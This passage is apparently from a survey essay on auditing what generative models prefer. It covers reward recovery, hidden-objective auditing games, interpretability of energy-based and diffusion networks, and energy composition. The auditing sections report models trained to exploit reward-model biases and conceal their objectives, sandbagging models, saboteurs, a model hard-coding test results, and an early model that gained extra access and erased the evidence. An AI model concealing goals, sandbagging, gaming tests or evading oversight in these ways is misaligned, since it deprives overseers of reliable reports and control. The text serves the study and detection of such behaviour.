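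More than one reward also fit the data. Training for 60 rounds produced 60 candidates, and Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified sentences about equally well but gave very different scores. Some mainly punished toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the application. It is more worrying for an auditor, because a model that avoids insults could behave differently from one that seeks out pleasantries when honesty requires criticism.

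A more cautious approach is to report the whole range of rewards that fit the behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) begins its three-stage audit by estimating a posterior over objectives, which assigns each candidate reward a probability given the demonstrations. If eight rewards fit equally well, the posterior would show all eight, but it can only cover the kinds of reward that the analyst included. The paper tests the audit on detoxification and helpfulness and leaves factuality and bias for later work.

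In the toxicity experiment, the researchers also knew what they were looking for. They sorted the training pairs by toxicity, and they suggest that anyone studying an unknown model choose prompts that capture "the property of interest". If the fine-tuning had also taught the model to flatter its users, the method would have been unlikely to reveal it from pairs sorted by toxicity.

### Asking the model to choose

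Researchers can also ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models about many such pairs. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that differences in utility predict the choices. They found that a single utility scale fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

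Critics usually object that such choices shift with the wording of the question. A model that picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever that option is, appears to have strong preferences, but reversing the order would reverse them all. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model with this habit picks each option 50% of the time overall and appears indifferent. They also report that utilities changed little when they varied the phrasing or the language.

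This answers the objection that the utilities are noise, but a forced choice can also make a very weak preference look strong. Suppose a model would answer "no preference" 95% of the time if it could, and otherwise leans towards one outcome. Without that option, it might choose that outcome every time, and the fitted utility would be large. The utilities also describe only what a model answers when asked, so a researcher would need separate tests to find out whether it acts on them.

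### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the researchers needed | What they checked the result against |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two diffusion models | A base model and an expert | The known goal, in mazes |
| EnergyFlow | Demonstrations by an expert who follows the Boltzmann formula | The success of agents trained on it |
| Implicit reward | The reference model and pairs of responses | Judgements by people or GPT-4 |
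| Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning | Outputs from before and after fine-tuning, sorted by toxicity | Toxicity labels |
| Fitted utilities | A list of outcomes | The model's own choices |

Diffusion models and language models don't differ consistently in what these methods require. Nuti and colleagues' method and the implicit reward both need an earlier model for comparison, so neither works if a company releases only its final model. EnergyFlow doesn't need an earlier model, but it relies on the expert acting rationally. If a demonstrator often makes the same mistake, the energy will rank that mistake as a preferred action.

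The clearest success came in the mazes, in large part because the problem was small. Nuti and colleagues could plot the reward over the entire maze and look for the highest point, so someone who didn't know the goal could have found it in most cases. Nobody can plot a reward over all possible texts or images, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine. To find out what Safe Stable Diffusion avoids, Nuti and colleagues used 4,703 prompts that other researchers had gathered because the prompts tend to produce unsafe images.

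## Audits of language models given a hidden objective

Researchers who recovered rewards from Safe Stable Diffusion and from detoxified language models knew in advance what to look for. In a hidden-objective audit, a blue team lacks that advantage because it must find an objective that a red team planted and kept secret. The red team knows the objective, so it can score the blue team's report. The best-known audits of this kind use autoregressive language models, so they test whether auditors can find an objective without an explicit energy function.

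### A model that exploits reward models

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the most influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to earn high scores by exploiting the systematic errors reward models make when judging responses, even if its answers got worse. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose odd habits included putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

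*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The model first learned about 52 biases of reward models from synthetic documents. It then learned to act on most of these biases through imitation and reinforcement learning. Finally, it learned to resist attempts to extract its objective. According to the documents, one of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to responses that admit to flaws in RLHF, which gives the model a reason to hide its objective.

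The second stage left out five biases. In the replication with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the model learned to exploit those five as well, although its training included only descriptions of them. A model that had learned only a list of habits would not be expected to do this, so the result is evidence of a more general objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not all teams succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

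Asking the model directly revealed little after it was trained to keep its objective secret, but changing its role helped. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% did when it completed a third-person text about the assistant. At these rates, 20 third-person texts have a 91% chance of including at least one that reveals something, compared with 21% for 20 user messages. Both techniques failed almost completely on the Llama replication, so their success depended on how the model had learned to hide its objective.

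Marks and colleagues' interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained partly on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard SAE for Llama and looked at the 20 most active features. One was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimals or recommending a film, and when it processed the synthetic documents. But the feature was also active for chemistry, and the researchers, who knew the model's hidden objective, were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team that didn't.

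In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent solved the game only 13% of the time and tended to hold on to early hypotheses too long. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too optimistic because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were crucial to winning.

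Searching the training data works well here because the documents state the biases explicitly. The search shows what the developers put into the data rather than what the model learned, and developers could do the same for any kind of model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe a network's internal activity in words. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with NLAs did better than baselines and could succeed without the training data.

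Individual biases are also easier to find than the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. On the Llama replication, this adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases, up from 2 without it, but the model's descriptions never included the objective of pleasing reward models.

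### Fifty-six models and many tools

A single target can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, with example conversations that show it or with synthetic documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder one has the model imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalises confessions.

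An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations in which another agent probed the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes internal activity towards that of honest answers | 22.3% |
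| Batch prefilling | Forces the opening words of many varied answers | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | Makes the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | Makes the model continue many texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only outputs. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

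How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and KTO. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Batch text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because these models had learned from texts describing their behaviour and could produce similar ones. An objective that emerges by accident may have no such description for an auditor to recover.

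Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found a gap between producing evidence and using it. In two thirds of runs, agents that could use the single-prompt version of text completion never tried it. Petri's conversations led agents to test for self-preservation, which they would otherwise hardly have considered. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected results, the SAE listed features about competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

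Sometimes the evidence led the agent to the hidden objective. Using ordinary chat, it discovered one model's scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when it had sparse autoencoder (SAE) features about AI governance to follow up, in 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity), and in 15 with batch text completion.

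Later work changed some of these rankings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83–91% on the document-trained models with an improved form of honesty steering, compared with 35–39% for the original. The original result was therefore weak evidence against steering in general. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59% over all 56 models.

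Another recent method makes a copy of the model that is more likely to confess to its hidden behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained ordinary Llama models to imitate the answers of 14 AuditBench models to everyday requests. The 14 originals were document-trained and had the milder concealment training. Under three increasingly direct prompts, the originals confessed in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers on average, and the imitators in up to 16%, 40% and 65%. Removing every training example that displayed the behaviour made no significant difference, so the imitators must have learned about it from subtler patterns in the answers. The gains were much smaller when the original model had gone through KTO.

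### Clearing models that have nothing to hide

AuditBench doesn't test whether auditors can recognise harmless models, because every target has a planted behaviour and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Prasanna and colleagues ran a check of this kind by imitating a model with no planted behaviour. The rate of false confessions was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours but reached 16.5% for the other two, mostly because the prompt pushed the model to name a goal.

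The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors would raise false alarms as well as whether they would catch deceptive models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team received five models. Two "sandbagged", meaning that they hid their abilities on some tests, and the other three were benign but had distracting habits. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three benign models as sandbaggers.

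With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved benign models too, so removing the unwanted behaviour was easier than establishing which models had it.

Anthropic had more success detecting overt saboteurs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's audit for new models on three saboteurs and two benign models, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

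The agent's reports and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, sometimes with a stated intention to do harm, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An inspector who relied on the average energy of a model's outputs could make a similar mistake, because a few very bad outputs hardly change an average.

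### Behaviours that nobody planted

These games show that people and AI agents can find some hidden objectives without an explicit energy function. They don't show that objectives that arise naturally are as easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that fine-tuning changes behaviour mainly through a few directions in the weights, which gives auditors a small set of changes to look for. One of its methods amplifies the differences between a fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's. These differences are closely related to the implicit reward, and amplifying them makes words that the fine-tuned model would rarely write more likely to appear. Results on planted objectives also depend on the training recipe. They do so "strongly and unpredictably", according to research by Szablewski and colleagues cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026).

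*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

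Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve on predictions made from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they leave concepts in the network's activity that are unrelated to the prompt. A secret word, for example, stands out in a conversation about something else, but the words "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. These results don't rule out that the tools help find an unknown objective, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

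Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, had better results with natural behaviours. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. Their measure is

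R = score after limited fine-tuning / score after full fine-tuning

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If full fine-tuning gives a score of 8 and limited fine-tuning a score of 6, R is 0.75.

Kane and colleagues tried this on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, using examples related to the hidden behaviour only by topic. The auditor still has to suspect the right topic, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

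Developers face this harder problem when they audit models for release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's investigations. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra access rights and then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described this clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

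There is no answer key for an audit of a released model, so a developer can say what the audit found but not what share of the model's unwanted preferences it found. Bazzani and Mossing note that NLA descriptions often contain false claims, and Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic mostly hedges when it presents this kind of evidence in reports on its new models.

### What a matched test would need

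None of these games compares a language model with a diffusion model or a generative energy-based model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test on another kind of model. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict medical outcomes. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, couldn't see the weights or files and could only write short programs that submitted invented patients and received the model's log-odds for each. Its access was much the same as that of an inspector who can evaluate an energy but can't read the network that computes it, although the medical models aren't generative.

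A fair comparison would start with data that every family of models can learn, such as images, which an autoregressive transformer can generate pixel by pixel. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a collection show a bicycle beside a red door. The red team could plant a preference for these pictures by giving them a reward of 1 and all others 0. It would then resample the collection, multiplying each picture's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. With β = 0.5, the favoured pictures become 7.4 times as common relative to the rest and make up 6.9% of the new collection. All models trained on it then have the same target distribution, and models trained on the original collection can serve as decoys without the planted preference.

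The red team would have to use networks of similar size and confirm that they had all learned the preference equally well. If the diffusion model drew the favoured scene in 6.9% of its pictures and the energy-based model in only 3%, the energy-based model would be harder to audit for reasons unrelated to its form. One pair of networks should differ only in the output layer, with one returning an energy and the other next-pixel probabilities. Adding a small Boltzmann machine would show how much of any advantage comes from a simple energy function.

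Each blue team would get the same number of hours and the same computing budget, because computing a log-probability takes one pass through the transformer but many through the diffusion model. Some teams should see only samples, some samples and scores, and some samples, scores and weights. Teams should rule out the decoys and identify the preference in one or two guesses.

Running the test on images would exclude the methods that exposed the most in AuditBench, because an auditor can't question an image model or have it complete a sentence. A second version of the test could use text and run once with questioning and once without, to show whether being able to evaluate an energy makes up for not being able to question the model.

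The test would also need many models. If auditors found the preference in 50% of the models in one family and 70% in another, a study would need about 93 independent audits per family for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated audits of the same model don't count as independent. Human teams could hardly do this many audits, but AI agents could. AuditBench ran them 16 times on each of its 56 models for each tool.

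## Studies of the internal workings of trained networks

If auditors could find a planted preference in the network itself, they would have less need to guess which outputs to test. An energy-based model makes this easier only if people can understand the network that computes the energy. Researchers can understand a network in the sense of explaining how it computes an output without finding out which outputs it favours.

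### The Energy Transformer

In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) chose an energy function first and derived the network's layers from it. They cut photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, hid half of them and trained the network to fill in the hidden ones. The network represents each patch as a vector and updates all the vectors repeatedly with one block of weights, whereas most transformers have different weights in every layer.

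The energy has two parts:

E = E_attention + E_memory

The attention energy is low when each patch's vector matches those of a few other patches that help to predict it. The memory energy is low when each patch resembles patterns stored in the weights:

E_memory = −Σ G(ξ_μ · g_A), summed over all patches A and stored patterns μ

where g_A is the normalised vector for patch A, ξ_μ is a stored pattern and G is a function that grows with the match between them. Suppose G(z) is z²/2 for positive z and zero otherwise. A match of 3 then contributes −4.5 to the energy, and a match of 1 contributes −0.5. Moving downhill adds each pattern to the patch in proportion to its match, so the better match has three times the pull.

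Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises if the steps are small enough. Its rate of change is

dE/dt = −(1/τ) Σ_A (∂E/∂g_A)ᵀ M_A (∂E/∂g_A)

where τ sets the speed and M_A describes how the normalised vector responds to changes in the original one. Normalisation makes M_A positive semi-definite, which means that no term in the sum can be negative. This guarantee restricts the design. The memory step has to use the same weights to match patterns and to write them back. Attention also needs an extra term, which makes each patch respond to the patches that attend to it.

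All the vectors stay in one space throughout the updates, so the decoder that turns the final vectors into pixels can also draw the intermediate ones. Hoover and colleagues used it to display 100 selected memories as small image patches, and to draw the gradient of each part of the energy at different times. Almost all the useful changes to the hidden patches came from attention early on, as it supplied the general structure, and nearly all came from the memories later, as they sharpened the details.

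This shows clearly how the network fills in a photograph, and it matches what the designers intended. It reveals less about which whole images have low energy, because each memory covers only a single patch. The memories also look much like the patterns that other image networks learn. The network had trouble with global structure, failing, for example, to draw both eyes of a white dog, and an inspector could not have predicted this by looking at the memories separately.

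### Energies that track difficulty

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, use a transformer to compute one energy value for each pair of context and candidate prediction. To predict the next token, the model starts from a random prediction and changes it in steps that lower the energy. The training loss compares the prediction with the actual next token.

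In the example sentences, easy tokens such as "the" and "but" reach low energies quickly, while the energies for "fox" and "problem" stay higher. A video version of the model gave high energies while the scene was nearly empty, lower ones when a blue garment came into view, and high ones again after it had gone. The energy seems to track how hard the next token or frame is to predict. An ordinary transformer's next-token probabilities already contain this information for text, but a standard video transformer returns one predicted frame without any probabilities, so the energy adds information there.

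These examples don't show why a particular energy is high, and the training loss doesn't determine it either. The loss depends only on the slopes of the energy, so all the energies in a context can shift by the same amount without changing the loss, as in energy-based robot policies. Adding 10 to every energy in the contexts where "the" comes next would make "the" look harder than "fox" without changing any prediction. Perhaps all predictions start at similar energies and the energy falls further for easy tokens, which researchers could test by comparing the starting values.

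Comparing energies within a single context avoids this problem and is informative. Choosing the lowest-energy prediction out of five improved results by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. Gladstone and colleagues tested models with up to 800 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They also report that the method performs poorly when there are many different good answers, probably because training encourages an energy function with a single minimum. Such a function is easy to search when inspecting the model, but it can't represent several separate preferences.

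The model in *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the architecture of a chatbot. Each token has its own energy, with an attention part and a feedforward part, and each pass through the network moves the token's vector along this energy's gradient, scaled by a matrix that can be learned. A token's energy also depends on the tokens before it, which are moving at the same time, so it can rise as well as fall. The researchers prove that it must eventually fall once the earlier tokens have settled, but only for a restricted choice of matrix. When they ran a model for 30 steps on nested arithmetic problems, the energies fluctuated before settling below their starting values. They therefore consider changes in energy an unreliable signal for when to stop computing.

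The energy formulation also reduced accuracy somewhat on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The recurrent GPT in this table reuses one block of weights, as NRGPT does, but has no energy function.

| Model | Parameters, equal width | Validation loss | Parameters, similar size | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
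| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At equal width, reusing the weights accounts for most of the loss in accuracy. NRGPT is also clearly worse than the recurrent GPT at similar size.

An inspector gets a number for every token at every step. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes this number as a summary of the network's state and tests whether it predicts how long people take to read each word. This treats the number as a measure of difficulty, which does not give the inspector a list of what the model favours.

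Dehmamy and colleagues suggest that developers could add terms to the energy that steer the model away from undesirable outputs. They expect such a model to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads) better than current models do, but they haven't tested this. The added terms would have to act on the network's internal vectors, so someone would first need to know which vectors lead to undesirable text. LeCun's guardrails depend on learned representations in the same way.

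Standard transformers can have energies of this kind too. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets each attention and feedforward layer as a single downhill step on a suitable energy. If ordinary language models can have such energies, then having one can't be what makes a network easier to understand.

### Why one energy favoured detours

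Chen and colleagues, whose Energy-Based Reasoners solved nearly all the hard Sudoku puzzles mentioned earlier, did find out why their model's energy took the values it did. Their network computes an energy for a hidden state, adjusts that state to lower the energy, and then decodes an answer from the state.

On Sudoku, solved puzzles ended at lower energies than unsolved ones. Choosing the lowest-energy result out of five raised accuracy from 99.4% to 99.9%, close to the accuracy of picking a correct result whenever one of the five was correct. The energy also matters to the network's performance. When Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill steps with directly learned updates and kept the rest of the set-up, accuracy on a single attempt fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. The loss again depends only on slopes, so it does not directly require correct answers to have the lowest energies, but the experiments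 found that they usually do.

The energy is the sum of one term per grid cell. In mazes where the task is to find the shortest path, the network learned negative terms for cells on the path, so longer detours could have lower energy. For example, if each path cell contributes −0.1 and all other cells contribute zero, a detour with ten extra cells lowers the energy by 1. Chen and colleagues changed the formula so that no term could be negative. The retrained network gave path cells larger terms than open cells, so unnecessary detours raised the energy.

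In this small case, researchers found an unwanted preference by inspecting the energy and corrected it. This worked because the designers had built the energy as a sum over cells and knew that shorter paths were better. The explanation also stops at the level of cells. A transformer computes each cell's term using information from the whole maze, and nobody has explained how it arrives at a particular value. A language model's negative log-probability is also a sum, with one term per token, so an inspector can look for suspicious terms in much the same way.

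### A transformer derived from a stated objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) describes another way to build a readable network. The designers of CRATE derived each of its layers from an objective they had written down. The objective favours representations that are compact, meaning that the tokens' vectors lie close to a few simple subspaces, and sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. Each layer first compresses the vectors, in a step that resembles attention, and then makes them sparser. In its simplest form, a sparsifying step with a threshold of 0.1 turns 0.05 into 0 and 0.8 into 0.7.

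Each layer of CRATE has a stated purpose, so researchers can check whether the trained layer fulfils it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that each layer of a trained CRATE reduced the measures of both compression and sparsity. Few other transformers allow this kind of test, because their designers never specified what each layer should do.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) applied the CRATE design to text and found its neurons significantly more interpretable than those of a standard transformer, with more consistent and distinctive patterns of activity. But CRATE predicted the next token less well than GPT-2, possibly because of the sparsifying step. Tubiana and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they used a sparsity penalty to make their protein model readable. Sparsity helped interpretability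 in both cases, even though CRATE does not return an energy for its outputs.

CRATE's stated objective describes how the network organises information, not which outputs it tends to produce. The network still learns its subspaces and patterns from data. A CRATE model trained on medical advice and one trained on insults would both compress their vectors and make them sparse, so an inspector who read only the objective couldn't tell them apart.

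### Predicting a diffusion model's pictures

The most complete account of a trained generative network in these studies concerns diffusion models not designed to be readable. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, predict the image that a trained model will produce from a given sample of noise. They do this without interpreting any weights, using the training images and the size of the neighbourhood that affects each pixel, which they measure on the trained network at each noise level.

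A network that learned the exact score of a finite set of noisy training images could only reproduce those images. Real diffusion models produce new ones, so they must fall short of their training objective. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which process images with small filters that slide across them. Each pixel's score depends only on nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule everywhere except near the edges.

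They then derived the best possible score under these two restrictions. If a noisy image is αx₀ + σε, as before, the score at pixel i is

sᵢ = Σ_p w_p · (α·c_p − xᵢ) / σ²

where p runs over all the patches in the training images, c_p is the value of the patch's centre pixel, and w_p is the probability that the neighbourhood of pixel i is a noisy copy of patch p. The sampler therefore pulls each pixel towards the centres of the training patches that its surroundings resemble most.

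Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one black image and one white one. Sampling with the exact score would produce only these two images. If the score at each pixel instead depends only on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, different parts of a picture can turn different colours. Let black be −1 and white be +1, with α² = σ² = 0.5. If the nine noisy values in a pixel's neighbourhood add up to 1, the odds that the patch came from the white image are exp(2α/σ²), or about 17 to 1, and the sampler pulls the pixel towards white. The finished picture can be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

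On four sets of small images, the predictions matched the pictures from the best-fitting type of network with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. The theory also explains why some of the trained models made the familiar mistake of drawing trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, the neighbourhoods are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg even if there are already two elsewhere.

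This comes close to a full read-out, since it gives a formula for the learned score and explains how that score differs from the training objective. But the formula generally isn't the gradient of an energy. In the black-and-white example, changing one neighbour has a large effect on a pixel whose surroundings are evenly mixed, but hardly any effect on a pixel whose surroundings are clearly white. If two such pixels are next to each other, the one in mixed surroundings responds much more strongly to the other than the other does to it. In a conservative field the two effects would be equal. So researchers can understand a network very well even if it doesn't define an energy. They would still have to generate pictures and count to find out how often the network draws three-legged trousers.

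The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such model, its predictions had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the exact score. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to discrete data but keeps the two restrictions. It leaves attention-based models to future work, including the diffusion models that generate text with a transformer.

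### Sparse autoencoders across model families

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't depend on a theory of the architecture, so researchers can use them on every kind of model compared here. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained them on the image generator SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in a single denoising step. The features were interpretable, and switching them on changed the pictures in recognisable ways. The same SAEs also worked without further training on SDXL Turbo running in four steps and on SDXL, which takes many steps.

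Naming features is often harder for images than for text, because pictures don't come divided into words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine two common ways of finding out what a feature in a vision model represents. Collecting pictures that activate the feature above some threshold tends to give borderline cases, while optimising a picture for maximum activation can give something unnatural. They propose sampling from

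q(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z

where p is the distribution of natural images and s is the feature's activation. A fine-tuned language model at its optimum has the same form, with a reward in place of the activation. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to draw the samples. The energy formulation is useful here for explaining a network that isn't itself an energy-based model.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer the closest comparison between diffusion and autoregressive models. They trained sparse autoencoders of the same width on the same text for two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two autoregressive models of matching size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. They output token probabilities for the masked positions and no energy, so the comparison tests a different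 way of generating text but not the effect of explicit energies.

One check replaced a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's loss. In the autoregressive models this usually raised the loss, as expected when a reconstruction loses information. In early layers of the diffusion models it sometimes lowered the loss. Wang and colleagues count this as a favourable result, and it suggests that the SAE kept what the model needed. But a reconstruction that improves the predictions also changes the model, so an inspector who studies it is studying a slightly different network from the one people use.

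Because diffusion models generate text over many steps, the researchers could also track which features were active as the text filled in. When the model filled in the tokens it was most confident about first, the active features changed a lot and then stabilised. They changed less when the order was random. The researchers also report that SAEs trained on a base diffusion model still worked after developers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so an auditor could use them to compare the same features before and after fine-tuning.

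To test whether features were interpretable, Wang and colleagues had one language model describe what activates a feature and another use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Scores from such tests need to be compared with scores from an untrained network. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so some of its features will have simple descriptions even though it has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper whose title states that automated interpretability metrics "Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers". It also cites work that questions whether SAEs are useful for probing. In the audits described earlier, SAEs helped with some planted behaviours but did not improve predictions about natural ones.

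A fairer test of the claim about energy-based models would be to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on an Energy-Based Transformer and an ordinary transformer matched in size and training data, with untrained copies of both as controls. If the energy model's features were easier to describe than the ordinary transformer's after training, but not in the untrained copies, the energy function would explain part of the difference.

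Even a correctly labelled feature doesn't show what a model prefers. A feature that responds to flattery could belong to a model that flatters its users or to one that detects flattery and avoids it. Circuit tracing, which follows how features influence each other on the way to an output, can help distinguish the two for a given prompt. A researcher would have to trace many well-chosen prompts to learn whether the model generally favours flattery.

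## Editing experiments: changing what a model prefers

A researcher can test what a flattery feature does by strengthening or weakening it and checking whether the model flatters users more or less. Developers also edit models to add or remove preferences. They can add one to an energy-based model (EBM) at run time by combining a second energy with the first, which leaves the trained weights unchanged. LeCun's proposed guardrail costs would work this way. Removing something the weights already contain is harder, and most of the evidence on it comes from diffusion and language models.

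### Arithmetic on energies

Suppose one energy function gives 0 to pictures of red objects and 3 to all others, and a second does the same for cubes. Three formulas combine them:

red AND cube: E = E_red + E_cube

red OR cube: E = −log(exp(−E_red) + exp(−E_cube))

cube, NOT red: E = E_cube − α·E_red

The second formula is a soft minimum, which stays close to the smaller of the two energies. α sets the strength of the negation in the third formula. If only four pictures exist and α = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

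| Picture | red AND cube | red OR cube | cube, NOT red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 90.7% | 47.6% | 4.5% |
| Red ball | 4.5% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| Blue cube | 4.5% | 25.0% | 90.7% |
| Blue ball | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Dai and Du explain a weakness in each formula. OR depends on the partition functions, so adding 2 to every energy in the red model cuts its share of the combination from a half to 12%, even though the change has no effect when that model is used alone. NOT can fail to define a distribution. If two normal distributions share a centre and α = 1, subtracting works only if the subtracted one is broader. If it is narrower, the energy keeps falling as inputs become more extreme.

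AND can count the same information twice. If 80% of the pictures behind both models show outdoor scenes, a plain sum raises the outdoor share to 94%, although nobody asked for more outdoor scenes. The remedy is to count the general energy E(x) once and add only what each condition c contributes:

E(x | c₁, …, cₙ) = E(x) + Σ (E(x | cᵢ) − E(x))

This is correct if the conditions are independent given x. Each model must also be accurate where the combination puts its probability, and the model may have had few training examples there.

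### Composing image models

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, tested these formulas on computer-drawn scenes. They trained one EBM on an object's position and another on its colour, combined the two without further training, and had a classifier check the pictures.

| Request | Object in the chosen position | Object in the chosen colour |
|---|---|---|
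| Position only | 98.4% | 20.1% |
| Colour only | 12.8% | 99.7% |
| Position AND colour | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Position AND NOT colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |

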